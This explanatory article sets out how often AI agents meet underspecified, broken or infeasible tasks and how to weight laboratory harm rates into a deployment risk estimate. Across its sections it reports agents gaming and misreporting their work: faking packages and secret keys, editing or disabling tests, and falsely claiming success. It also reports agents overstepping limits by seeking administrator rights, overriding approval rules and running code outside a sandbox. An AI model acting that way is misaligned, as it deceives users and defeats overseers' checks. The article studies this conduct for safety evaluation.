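# How often AI agents meet blocked or impossible tasks, and how to weight laboratory harm rates by that frequency

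## What blocked tasks are and what laboratory harm rates measure

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell for running commands, a file editor or a browser. A coding agent asked to fix a bug can read the code, change it, run the tests and report back on its own. But some tasks can't be completed properly, for example because the agent lacks a password, the file it has to edit is locked, or two requirements contradict each other. In laboratory tests that deliberately create this situation, some agents stop and explain the problem, while others fake a result, break a rule or damage something to finish.

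Much of the recent research refers to one incident from July 2026. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations went outside their test environment and ran unauthorized code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), the agents had tasks that were impossible under their configuration, and they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem.

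How much harm of this kind to expect in everyday use depends on how often agents get stuck and how they behave when they do. Laboratories have produced many figures for the behaviour, but figures for the frequency are scarce.

### Runs, sessions and four types of task

A run is one attempt at a task in a test, and a session is one stretch of real use. Most runs start from a single task that a researcher prepared and end when the agent stops or reaches a limit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. These sessions contain over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly thirteen prompts and more than a hundred tool calls each. One session can therefore include several tasks, with a single blocked task among otherwise routine work.

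A blocked task is one that the agent cannot complete at all, or cannot complete properly without more information, a repair or a permission. All other tasks are ordinary, such as renaming a function throughout a project with working tests to confirm the result. Blocked tasks come in three types.

An underspecified task leaves out something the agent needs in order to know what counts as success. An everyday example is a vague feature request. In a case that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in real logs and describe in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a developer asked for pagination on a results page, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. *Kaer* (2026), a study of systems made of several agents, defines an underspecified instruction as one with incompatible readings that lead to different outputs, where nothing in the instruction or the inputs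 selects one. No part of the instruction is wrong, and one question to the right person would settle which reading is meant. Contradictory instructions often count as underspecified too, as long as their author can say which one to follow. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted 1,131 such gaps in 300 programming and database tasks. Of the gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions.

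In a broken task, the request is clear but the tests, tools, data or environment are defective, and somebody could repair them. For example, a test suite might not start because the Python installation is damaged. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, made such tasks by adding faults to solvable bug fixes, such as a read-only disk, test files the agent cannot read, or a missing package. If the agent is allowed to make the repair itself, or the fault clears when the agent tries again, the task is an ordinary one with an extra step.

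An infeasible task is one that no permitted sequence of actions can complete. For example, no honest solution can succeed if the specification requires a function to return 4, a test passes only if it returns 5, and the instructions are to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) generated hundreds of tasks like this for *ImpossibleBench*. The obstacle can also be a fact about the world. One task in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An infeasible task that a laboratory builds on purpose is called an impossible task.

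### A task can become blocked midway, and for one agent only

Few blocked tasks look blocked at the start. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues call a task a "trap" if its input seems usable until the agent reads something in its environment. For example, an agent handling a shop's exchanges may not learn that an order belongs to a different customer until it opens the order. It is reasonable for the agent to start such a task, but continuing after the discovery would be a mistake.

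Trinh and colleagues measured how many of the gaps in a task are hidden at first. On their database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the right question about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and run queries, but 11% when it had only the task description. Counting blocked tasks from users' opening requests will presumably miss many for the same reason.

Once work is under way, evidence that an agent needs outside help tends to come quickly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues specified, for each fault, what an agent must have seen before it can know that it needs such help. One error message is not enough; for a missing package, the agent must also have tried and failed to install or download it. Across the faults that only outside help could clear, agents had sufficient evidence after about seven and a half steps on average. In one run, an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a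 bug in a folder it had no right to change. By its fifth step, it had seen its edit fail, looked up who owned the file, and failed to change the permissions. It then tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and continued until it had used up its 80 steps.

Whether a task is blocked also depends on the agent's tools and access. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the researchers ran several agents on a task, noted which tools every successful run had used, and then removed those tools. This made the task infeasible without changing the wording of the request. Matter's test projects are similar. One needs a package from a private server for which the agent has no credentials. With the credentials, the setup would be routine.

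Tasks that exceed an agent's ability are harder to classify. Feng and colleagues decide in advance whether a task is feasible, given the authorization, information and resources available and the alternatives the user would accept, and they add that a weak agent's failure does not make a task infeasible. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues also treat feasibility as a property of the task, while success depends on the agent as well. This distinction is sensible for scoring, but a task that is too hard for a certain agent is still blocked for that agent without being underspecified, broken or infeasible, and the temptation to fake a result may be much the same. A scheme with four types counts such tasks as ordinary. Some of the misconduct on "ordinary" tasks will then come from agents that lacked the ability to do them, and that part should change with every new model, whereas a block such as a missing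 password remains however capable the model is.

### What counts as harm

A harm rate is the share of runs or sessions of a given task type in which the agent does something that a stated rule counts as harmful. The rate depends heavily on that rule, and studies of blocked tasks use quite different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Some studies measure how often agents cheat to pass tests. Matter gave agents software projects that required an unobtainable package, so the tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or tampered with the tests. It counts every passing run as fabrication and every other run as "not fabricated", including honest refusals and runs that stalled or ran out of time. An agent can therefore have a low fabrication rate without ever telling its user about the problem.

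A false report of success is a different outcome. Feng and colleagues' category for it includes claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them, and they check the claim against independent evidence. A false report can also come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the computer and decides when the job is complete. In Matter's experiments, the harness marked most of the fabricated setups as successful.

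Other studies measure whether the agent exceeded its authority. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in invented companies and public institutions where finishing the assignment meant overriding a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that still lacked an approval. It counts a violation if the logs and server show that the protected item changed. It ignores the agent's reasoning and final report, so an agent that breaks the rule and admits it scores the same as one that hides it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead count attempts, so an agent that guesses at an administrator password has made an unsafe request even if the system rejects it. The same failed attempt could score as harmless on a test that checks only for effects.

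Destroyed data is the outcome most people would worry about first, but it usually makes up a small part of a broader score. Fourteen of the 97 scenarios by Lee and colleagues concern it, and they involve protected items such as mailboxes that a company must keep for a lawsuit. A rule that counts deletions as harm also needs exceptions. Feng and colleagues distinguish deleting a user's existing work from cleaning up temporary files that the agent created during the task.

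One run can combine several of these. When Matter added a security check whose secret key was not available anywhere, an agent invented a key, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the test's expected value to match.

Tang and colleagues examined logs of 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes, misreported its own work in 22.58%, and gone beyond the scope of the request in 10.20% (these categories can overlap). Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in only eleven episodes (0.07%), which makes constraint violations more than 500 times as common. Most of the episodes had nothing to do with impossible tasks, but the difference shows why a "violation rate" should not be read as a rate of serious damage.

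Harm rates also depend on whether they count tasks or single runs. Feng and colleagues ran each task four times per agent and called the task compromised if any run did harm. Across all their combinations of model and harness, 55.0% of tasks were compromised, while the average harm rate for a single run was 46.0%. Their tasks mostly test resistance to dangerous requests and planted instructions, and only some are blocked. They also left out any task whose harmless twin the agent failed to complete, because an agent that cannot do the work may look safe for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues found this problem with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model whose good behaviour was partly a failure to do the job, since it often used none of the work tools.

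### Conditional and overall rates

Suppose a laboratory finds that an agent does something harmful in 30% of its runs on impossible tasks. This 30% is a conditional rate, P(harm | infeasible), the probability of harm given that the task is infeasible. It does not determine the overall rate, P(harm), which is the share of all sessions that include a harmful action.

In a hypothetical example, agents cause harm in 30% of infeasible tasks, both in the laboratory and in real use. If 10 of every 1,000 real sessions involve an infeasible task, 3 of the 1,000 include harm from this source (0.3%). If 200 do, 60 include such harm (6%). The risk is twenty times higher in the second case, although the laboratory harm rate is the same. A full calculation also includes harm in ordinary, underspecified and broken tasks, weighting each type's harm rate by its frequency and adding the results.

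Published figures are easy to misread in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The 48% comes from difficult or impossible tasks, with the model running without its production safeguards, so it does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in half of the work people gave it. The 0% also needs careful interpretation. In a later note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

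Figures from real use can be conditional too. Tang and colleagues' 38.33% is a share of episodes in which a developer objected, not of sessions. Baumann and colleagues report an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but note that it covers only the sessions their tool captured. If abandoned sessions that the tool missed made up 10% of all sessions, and each scored zero, the average would drop to 65.9.

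### Why testers build impossible tasks anyway

Even if the overall rate is what matters for risk, tasks that nobody would set in earnest are worth studying, partly because misconduct is easy to identify when a task is impossible. When an agent passes the tests on an ordinary task, someone has to read the code to find out whether it solved the problem or found a shortcut. On a task with no honest solution, a pass proves that the agent took a shortcut. ImpossibleBench and Matter's unobtainable packages both rely on this principle.

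The other reason is that harmful cases are rare in real sessions. In the invented example above, 1% of sessions are infeasible and 30% of those go wrong, so a researcher would have to search about 100,000 real sessions to find 300 harmful cases, and would need a reliable way of recognising each one. A thousand laboratory runs of infeasible tasks would produce as many at the same 30% rate. Rare and serious outcomes are even harder to find in logs, as the eleven cases in 20,574 sessions show.

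Built tasks also let researchers change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues put the same rule in either the user's request or a company document and kept the rest of the environment the same, so they could attribute the difference in violations to where the rule appeared. A conditional rate is enough for that kind of comparison, or for ranking two models on the same tasks, even if no one knows how common the situation is.

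Lee and colleagues wanted to make sure that an agent could only break the rule or stop short, so they kept every approver away until the task was over and gave the agent no way to send a colleague a request. This makes the test less like many real offices, where the agent could have asked.

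## The formula that combines frequencies with harm rates

The full calculation for all task types is a weighted sum. Write wₖ for the deployment frequency of task type k, which is the share of real sessions that belong to that type, and hₖ for its harm rate. The deployment risk R, meaning the expected share of real sessions with a harmful action, is then

R = Σ wₖhₖ

where Σ means adding over all the types. With ordinary, underspecified, broken and infeasible tasks, there are four terms to add.

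### Where the sum comes from

The formula is an application of the law of total probability. Pick one real session at random, and let H mean that it contains a harmful action and Tₖ that it belongs to type k. If every session belongs to exactly one type, the harmful sessions split cleanly into harmful ordinary ones, harmful underspecified ones and so on, so their probabilities add up:

P(H) = Σ P(H and Tₖ)

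The chance that a session is infeasible and also goes wrong equals the chance that it is infeasible, multiplied by the chance that an infeasible session goes wrong. Doing the same for every type gives

P(H) = Σ P(Tₖ) × P(H | Tₖ)

The formula holds however agents behave. If both factors are known for real sessions, it gives the exact overall harm rate, but the harmful sessions have then already been counted, so the formula is hardly needed. It is useful when P(H | Tₖ) is unknown for real sessions and a laboratory rate is used instead. This requires the transfer assumption, that a task type has the same harm rate in real use as in the laboratory. That assumption is an empirical claim and may well be false, for instance if agents behave better when they recognise a test.

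### Types that don't overlap, and one unit throughout

Survey statisticians call such types strata. Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu, in *An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification*, define strata as non-overlapping subsets that together make up a population. Task types can overlap. A session with a vague request and a damaged test suite is both underspecified and broken, and counting it under both types makes the frequencies add up to more than 100% and counts its harm twice. One workable rule is to classify each session by its most seriously blocked task, ranking infeasible first, then broken, then underspecified. Sessions that nobody can classify also need to be counted, because dropping them amounts to assuming that they go wrong as often as the rest.

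The frequencies and the harm rates must also refer to the same unit. If 0.5% of tasks are infeasible and a session contains ten tasks, each with an independent chance of being infeasible, about 4.9% of sessions contain at least one infeasible task. Using 0.5% as the session frequency would understate it by a factor of almost ten. If the unit is the session, the harm rate must also cover the whole session, including the routine work around the blocked task.

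*Guidelines for statistical testing*, a handbook on estimating software reliability, recommends choosing a unit that fits the way a system fails. A nuclear reactor's protection function acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its natural measure is the probability of failure per demand. Failures per hour make more sense for the control function, which runs all the time. An agent that meets a blocked task resembles the protection function because this kind of harm can occur only when a task is blocked.

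Counting a task as harmful if any of several attempts goes wrong also changes the unit, and with many attempts the resulting rate can be far higher than the rate for a single attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small chat models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The 74.0% figure would greatly overstate the harm rate for someone who asks once. The number of attempts also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more of them after 1,000 answers per request.

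### A worked example with four types

All the numbers in this example are invented, and no one has measured a full set of weights like these.

| Task type | Deployment frequency | Harm rate | Harmful sessions per million | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.05% | 425 | 15% |
| Underspecified | 12% | 0.3% | 360 | 13% |
| Broken | 2.5% | 2% | 500 | 18% |
| Infeasible | 0.5% | 30% | 1,500 | 54% |
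| All sessions | 100% | 0.2785% | 2,785 | 100% |

The deployment risk is 0.2785%, or 2,785 harmful sessions per million. Infeasible tasks make up one session in 200 but account for 54% of the harmful sessions. Ordinary tasks account for more harmful sessions than underspecified ones because they are so common, even though the agent causes harm on only one ordinary task in 2,000. If the agent caused no harm on infeasible tasks, it would still cause harm in 1,285 sessions per million.

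Treating the 30% as the overall rate would overstate the risk by a factor of about 108. The unweighted average of the four harm rates is 8.1%, which is still 29 times too high. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type produces this average if it reports one total. The same mistake has a real example in hospital statistics. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) found that the plain average of death rates across US hospitals was much higher than the average risk that patients faced. Small hospitals had higher death rates but treated relatively few people, and the plain average counted each of them as heavily as a large one.

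If infeasible tasks made up 0.05% of sessions instead of 0.5%, and ordinary tasks made up the difference, R would fall to about 0.144%. This tenfold cut in frequency only roughly halves the risk because the other three types contribute as much as before, or slightly more. If infeasible tasks instead rose to 5% of sessions, again at the expense of ordinary ones, R would be about 1.63%, nearly six times the original figure.

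Moving a share of sessions from one type to another changes R by that share times the difference between the two types' harm rates. Moving one percentage point from ordinary to infeasible adds 0.2995 points to R, while moving one from ordinary to underspecified adds 0.0025. An error in the infeasible frequency therefore changes R about 120 times as much as an equal error in the underspecified frequency. If harm rates are similar to these, most of the counting effort should go into infeasible sessions, the rarest type.

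### When two models change places

Which of two models is safer can also depend on the weights. Model A in the table below has the harm rates used above. Model B causes harm a third as often on infeasible tasks, perhaps because its developer trained it to stop and ask, but twice as often on ordinary ones. These figures are also invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, ordinary | 0.05% | 0.1% |
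| Harm rate, underspecified | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Harm rate, broken | 2% | 2% |
| Harm rate, infeasible | 30% | 10% |
| R if 0.5% of sessions are infeasible | 0.279% | 0.221% |
| R if 0.05% of sessions are infeasible | 0.144% | 0.176% |

A test made only of impossible tasks will always favour model B. In real use, B is safer only if more than about 0.21% of sessions involve an impossible task. Below that rate, A is safer.

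This can happen only because the two sets of rates cross. If one model were at least as good as the other on every type, no set of weights applied to both could rank it lower. Curtin and Klein give a real example in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, written for the US National Center for Health Statistics. In 1960, white men in metropolitan counties had lower death rates than white men elsewhere below the age of 40, and higher rates above it. Curtin and Klein recommend comparing such groups age by age, without a single summary figure. This is good advice for describing two models, but a company that has to release one of them still needs an overall figure, so it has to find out the weights.

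A comparison between two models can also reverse when they have different users. Curtin and Klein construct a case with two communities of 10,000 people. Community B's death rate is higher than community A's at every age, by 10 deaths per 1,000. Yet B's overall rate is 40 per 1,000 and A's is 50, because 60% of A's residents are 65 or older, compared with 10% of B's. When both communities are given the same age mix, the rates are 42 for A and 52 for B. Similarly, an agent that hobbyists use on small, tidy projects could have fewer recorded incidents than a better-behaved agent that engineers use on their worst repositories.

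### Death rates and the choice of standard population

Curtin and Klein use direct standardisation, which is the same calculation as the weighted sum. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to a dispute in London over Christmas 1843. Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by the average age at which their inhabitants died. In January 1844 the actuary F. G. P. Neison replied that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and calculated what each district's figure would have been if its population had the same age mix as the metropolis. In modern notation the standardised rate is Σ sᵢαᵢ, where αᵢ is the district's death rate at age i and sᵢ is the share of people of that age in the standard population. For AI agents, αᵢ is the harm rate on task type i and sᵢ is that task type's share of real sessions.

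Curtin and Klein stress that an age-adjusted rate is only useful for comparisons and that its absolute size means nothing, because the standard population is a convention. (American statisticians were still using the 1940 population when Curtin and Klein wrote in 1995.) Deployment risk, by contrast, is supposed to have a meaningful size, so its weights have to describe the sessions that will actually take place. If the weights are invented or taken from the composition of a benchmark, R is only useful for ranking models.

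Epidemiologists also worked out when such a calculation is valid. According to a 1980 guide by Freeman and Holford, cited by Keiding and Clayton, there must be no interaction between population and composition. For agents, this means that each task type must have the same harm rate in real use as in the laboratory, which is the transfer assumption again. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim later classed direct standardisation as a "transport formula", a rule for applying results from one setting to another, and argued that the right formula depends on what causes the two settings to differ.

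Indirect standardisation, a second method in Neison's paper, offers a way to check the assumption. It compares the number of deaths in a group with the number expected from standard rates. In 1851 Neison counted 357 deaths among people "of intemperate habits", when general population rates would have produced 110, a ratio of about 3.25. The calculation doesn't require knowing the ages of those who died. A company that knew its total number of harmful sessions and the frequency of each task type could calculate the same ratio for an agent without knowing the task type of each harmful session. If the laboratory rates predicted 2,785 harmful sessions in a million and careful checking found 1,114, the ratio would be 0.4, and at least some of the laboratory rates would be too high for real use. A ratio near 1 would be weaker evidence, since errors in different task types can cancel out.

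### Surveys, and a weight for every run

Survey researchers use the weighted sum to correct for samples that don't match the population. *Poststratification and weighting adjustments* (Gelman and Carlin, 2000) describes a sample of 90 men and 110 women from a population that is half male and half female. Poststratification averages the men's and women's answers separately and gives each average a weight of one half. It is called "post" because researchers sort people into groups after drawing the sample. Sorting afterward suits agent sessions well, because a blocked task often looks ordinary until the work is under way, and a researcher may be able to classify a session only after reading it to the end.

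Pollsters normally take population shares from a census, but no census of agent sessions exists. Gelman and Carlin mention a solution to a similar problem. Party identification predicts whether people approve of the US president, but only opinion polls measure it. Because it changes slowly, Reilly and Gelman could estimate each party's share from a long series of small weekly polls and use these estimates as weights. This reduced the variance of their approval figures by a factor of about 1.3. Repeated small samples of agent sessions could supply weights in the same way if the mix of tasks also changes slowly.

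The survey version of the formula can also be applied by weighting each observation. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, gives a sampled person's weight as their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 runs, 250 of each type, and weights them to match the deployment frequencies in the worked example. An ordinary run gets a weight of 85% divided by 25%, or 3.4. An underspecified run gets 0.48, a broken one 0.1 and an infeasible one 0.02. Adding up the weights of the harmful runs and dividing by 1,000 gives the same expected harm rate as before, 0.2785%.

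Given these weights, the equal split includes too few ordinary runs. At a harm rate of 0.05%, 250 ordinary runs will most likely include no harmful one, in which case the estimate misses 15% of the true risk. If one occurs, it adds 0.34 percentage points to the estimate, more than the whole of R. Laboratories that concentrate on impossible tasks measure the largest term well but learn little about harm in ordinary work, which takes far more runs to measure.

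In principle each task could have its own weight, with no types at all. If p_real(x) is the probability that task x comes up in real use and p_lab(x) the probability that the laboratory selects it, then

R = the average over laboratory runs of harm(x) × p_real(x) / p_lab(x)

where harm(x) is 1 if the run on task x was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. Statisticians call the ratio an importance weight. Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's answers. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

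The method requires that the altered model be able to produce every answer the original can. For tasks, this means the laboratory must have some chance of including anything that comes up in real use and can go wrong, because no weight can make up for a kind of task that the laboratory never runs. Angell and colleagues could compute their ratios because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give. Nobody has such a probability for a user's request, so in practice the weights have to come from the shares of broad types of task. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work fill this gap by modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating frequencies from that "in-the-wild" distribution.

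### Operational profiles in software testing

The closest precedent is in software engineering, where testers also face more possible inputs than they could try. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use the term operational profile for a list of a program's inputs and how often each occurs. If testers choose cases at random in these proportions, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In an example from Musa's 1999 slides, 18% of operations are answered voice calls with no pager involved, 17% are similar calls that go unanswered, and 15% are fax calls.

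Tests drawn in proportion to the profile need no weights, because the sample already has the right mix of tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to forecast rare misbehaviour from a small set of queries. It assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and leaves shifts between the two to later research. Proportional testing is inefficient for studying blocked tasks, since only one run in 200 would involve an infeasible task in the worked example.

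Musa and Ackerman also addressed this. Testers may skip repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, which makes failures come faster than in normal use. They then divide the measured failure rate by a "testing-compression factor", which is two in Musa and Ackerman's example. For a laboratory that ran only infeasible tasks, the corresponding factor in the worked example would be about 108, and it would change whenever the weights or the other harm rates did. Because this correction is so large, it is better to correct for each task type separately.

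*Guidelines for statistical testing* reports Musa's experience that building the profile took more effort than any other part of the approach, averaging about two person-months for an 18-month project with ten developers. The benefit could be considerable. In one telephone system, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of the use. The handbook also warns that errors in the profile can in theory put the estimated failure probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Some authors argue that realistic errors have little effect, but according to the handbook there was too little experience to know in advance which approximations are safe. In the worked example, the effect of an error depends on which frequency is wrong.

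A reliability figure depends on the operational profile behind it, so it has to be recalculated when the profile changes. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to recalculate a worst-case bound from the change in how often each part of a program runs. The recalculation is simpler for agents, as long as the laboratory publishes a harm rate for each type. A bank and a games studio could then each use their own frequencies to get their own R from the same runs, which they couldn't do with a single pooled percentage.

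### Exposure classes in car safety

Sometimes there are no percentages to put into the formula. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, uses classes instead. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) quotes the standard's definition of exposure as being in an operational situation that can be hazardous if it coincides with the failure under analysis. Operational situations include driving, parking and maintenance. Exposure is the counterpart of a deployment frequency because it describes how often the dangerous circumstances arise, whether or not anything fails.

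The classes start at E0, which Automotive IQ's *Car safety* describes as "incredibly unlikely", followed by E1 for very low probability and E2 for low. Engineers also rate how severe the injuries could be, from S0 to S3, and how well the driver could keep control. A table then converts the three ratings into a required safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest. In an example from Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a situation that has medium probability (E3) and is normally controllable (C2) but could be fatal (S3) requires level B.

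The result sets requirements for the design process but doesn't estimate how many accidents to expect, so exposure classes can't replace the formula. They do offer a systematic way to proceed when frequencies are known only roughly. For agents, we might be able to say with some confidence that infeasible tasks make up between 0.05% and 0.5% of sessions. In the worked example, this alone would place R between 0.144% and 0.279%. The controllability rating also has a parallel, since a developer who reviews an agent's changes before they take effect can prevent some of the harm.

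Carmakers' experience suggests some caution about rough classes too. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* says exposure is one of the harder things to predict, and warns that the standard's tables of example situations can lead engineers to set it too high. People who have spent months building impossible tasks could easily make a similar mistake and overestimate how often agents meet them.

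### How finely to divide the tasks

Using four types is convenient, but the derivation works with any number. *Software Reliability Theory* describes the usual practice of grouping program runs that involve similar processing, and combining them into broader domains when listing every operation is impractical. For agents, each group should contain tasks with a similar risk of harm.

The harm rate of a broad type depends on the mix of tasks it contains. Suppose half the infeasible tasks in a laboratory are contradictory tests, on which the agent does harm 55% of the time, and half are requests for records that don't exist, on which it does harm 5% of the time. The average is 30%. If only a tenth of the infeasible tasks in real use are contradictory tests, the average there is 10%, and R in the worked example falls from 0.2785% to 0.1785%. The transfer assumption fails for infeasible tasks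 as a whole because the mix differs, even though the agent's harm rate on each kind of task is the same in both places.

Small differences between tasks may have large effects on harm rates. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request, none of them meant to trick the models that would receive them. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. These were single questions to chat models, and blocked agent tasks may not be as sensitive to small changes, but the result makes it doubtful that any broad type of task has the same harm rate wherever it occurs.

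A nineteenth-century example shows how much a finer division can change the result. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a table by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard on the 341 deaths of doctors between 1815 and 1870. Applying the death rates for Denmark as a whole to the doctors' ages gives 301 expected deaths, which makes medicine look like an unhealthy profession. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside gives 392, which makes it look healthy, because many of the doctors lived in Copenhagen, where people of any profession died younger. Westergaard advised dividing the data until a further division no longer changes the result.

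That rule works only while each group has enough data. Gelman and Carlin describe the conflict in opinion polls, where finer groups make it more plausible that the people in the sample resemble those outside it, but leave fewer people in each group. Sorting US adults by sex, ethnicity, age, education and state produces 3,200 groups, and most of them will be empty in a poll of 1,500. Curtin and Klein suggest 25 deaths across all age groups as a very rough minimum for an age-adjusted rate. To produce 25 harmful runs, an agent that does harm in 30% of runs needs about 83 attempts on average, while one that does harm in 0.05% of runs needs 50,000.

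Splitting a type of task changes R only if the parts have different harm rates and also occur in different proportions in the laboratory and in real use. If agents cheat equally often in Python and Java, for example, there is no reason to separate the two, even if a benchmark covers them unevenly. The cause of the block is a more promising way to split tasks, because agents plausibly react differently to a missing password than to a contradictory test, and benchmarks contain more of whichever is easier to build.

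A hierarchical model can ease the conflict somewhat by estimating all the groups together and pulling the figures for small groups towards what the larger pattern would predict. Gelman and Carlin report a test on US pre-election polls in which this method came closer to the actual result than conventional weighting in 41 of 48 states. For agents, such a model could estimate the harm rate for missing passwords partly from runs where other permissions were missing.

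Narrowly defined task types also have to be recognisable in records of real use, because each type needs a frequency as well as a harm rate. Researchers know whether a laboratory task is infeasible because they built it, but someone reading a log may see only that the agent tried for an hour and gave up. The task could have been broken, infeasible, or ordinary but too hard for the agent. If two types can't be told apart in the logs, it is better to merge them in the laboratory data too, and to mix the laboratory tasks in whatever proportions seem most realistic.

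## Harm rates measured on impossible tasks in the laboratory

Much of the laboratory work on impossible tasks is based on ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues released in October 2025. Published rates of misconduct on these tasks range from 0% to over 90%, and in one case the rate varied that much for the same model on the same problems. Much of the variation is due to differences in the instructions, the tools and whether the model could opt out of the task.

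### How ImpossibleBench makes a task impossible

Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two established coding benchmarks: 103 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent has to fix real bugs in open-source projects. In both, the agent succeeds if its code passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks that compare what a piece of code does with what it should do.

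Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, then altered the tests in one of two ways. In the one-off version, it changed a single expected value, such as from 4 to 5. In the conflicting version, it kept the original test and added a second one that required a different result for the same input. An agent can spot the conflict from the tests alone, but to spot a one-off change it has to compare the tests with the specification.

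Agents could read and edit the tests, submit several times, and see which tests had failed after each attempt. They were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were flawed. Every pass counts as cheating. Judging the transcripts instead would be much less accurate. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models do this, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug fixes. A laboratory that relied on such a reviewer might have recorded a true cheating rate of 54% on the bug fixes as 23–35%.

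### Rates by model and benchmark

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models in the study, cheated on 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 2.9% of the one-off puzzles (three of 103). On the conflicting bug fixes, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%, and the eight models averaged 38%.

Some of the gap between puzzles and bug fixes may come from the tools. For the puzzles, agents only submitted code, while for the bug fixes they had a shell, Python and a text editor. Most models cheated more when Zhong and colleagues gave them the fuller set of tools.

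In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier bug fixes than on those of harder ones, possibly because cheating in a large codebase also takes some understanding of it. By contrast, Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a benchmark on which models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder variants. (Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend.) Rogero also finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Two studies found that they generally do, one with GPT models as the exception and the other with Claude models, while a third found the opposite. One model's cheating rate is therefore a poor predictor of its successor's.

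Training can also change the rate quickly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b for 50 steps in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its rate on the impossible puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. Models first taught written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat.

Figures for impossible tasks outside coding are rarer. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports results for impossible tasks in which the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of these tasks, compared with 37.5% of impossible coding problems. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 24.0% and 45.0%.

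### Instructions and access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings of the instructions on the conflicting puzzles, all of which forbade editing the tests. In the loosest, they asked the agent to implement the function as specified and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they asked it to examine the tests critically and to stop and explain if it found a flaw. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles under the two loosest wordings. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%.

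The wording did not significantly change how many of the original, solvable puzzles the models got right. A developer who tests an agent only on ordinary tasks therefore could not tell that one wording is much safer than another.

The wording mattered less on the bug fixes. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The headline figures all come from strict prompts, which Zhong and colleagues had refined to reduce cheating. Few users would add a paragraph about what to do if the tests are wrong, so the rates under the looser prompt are probably closer to those for everyday requests, unless the company that supplies the agent adds such a paragraph itself.

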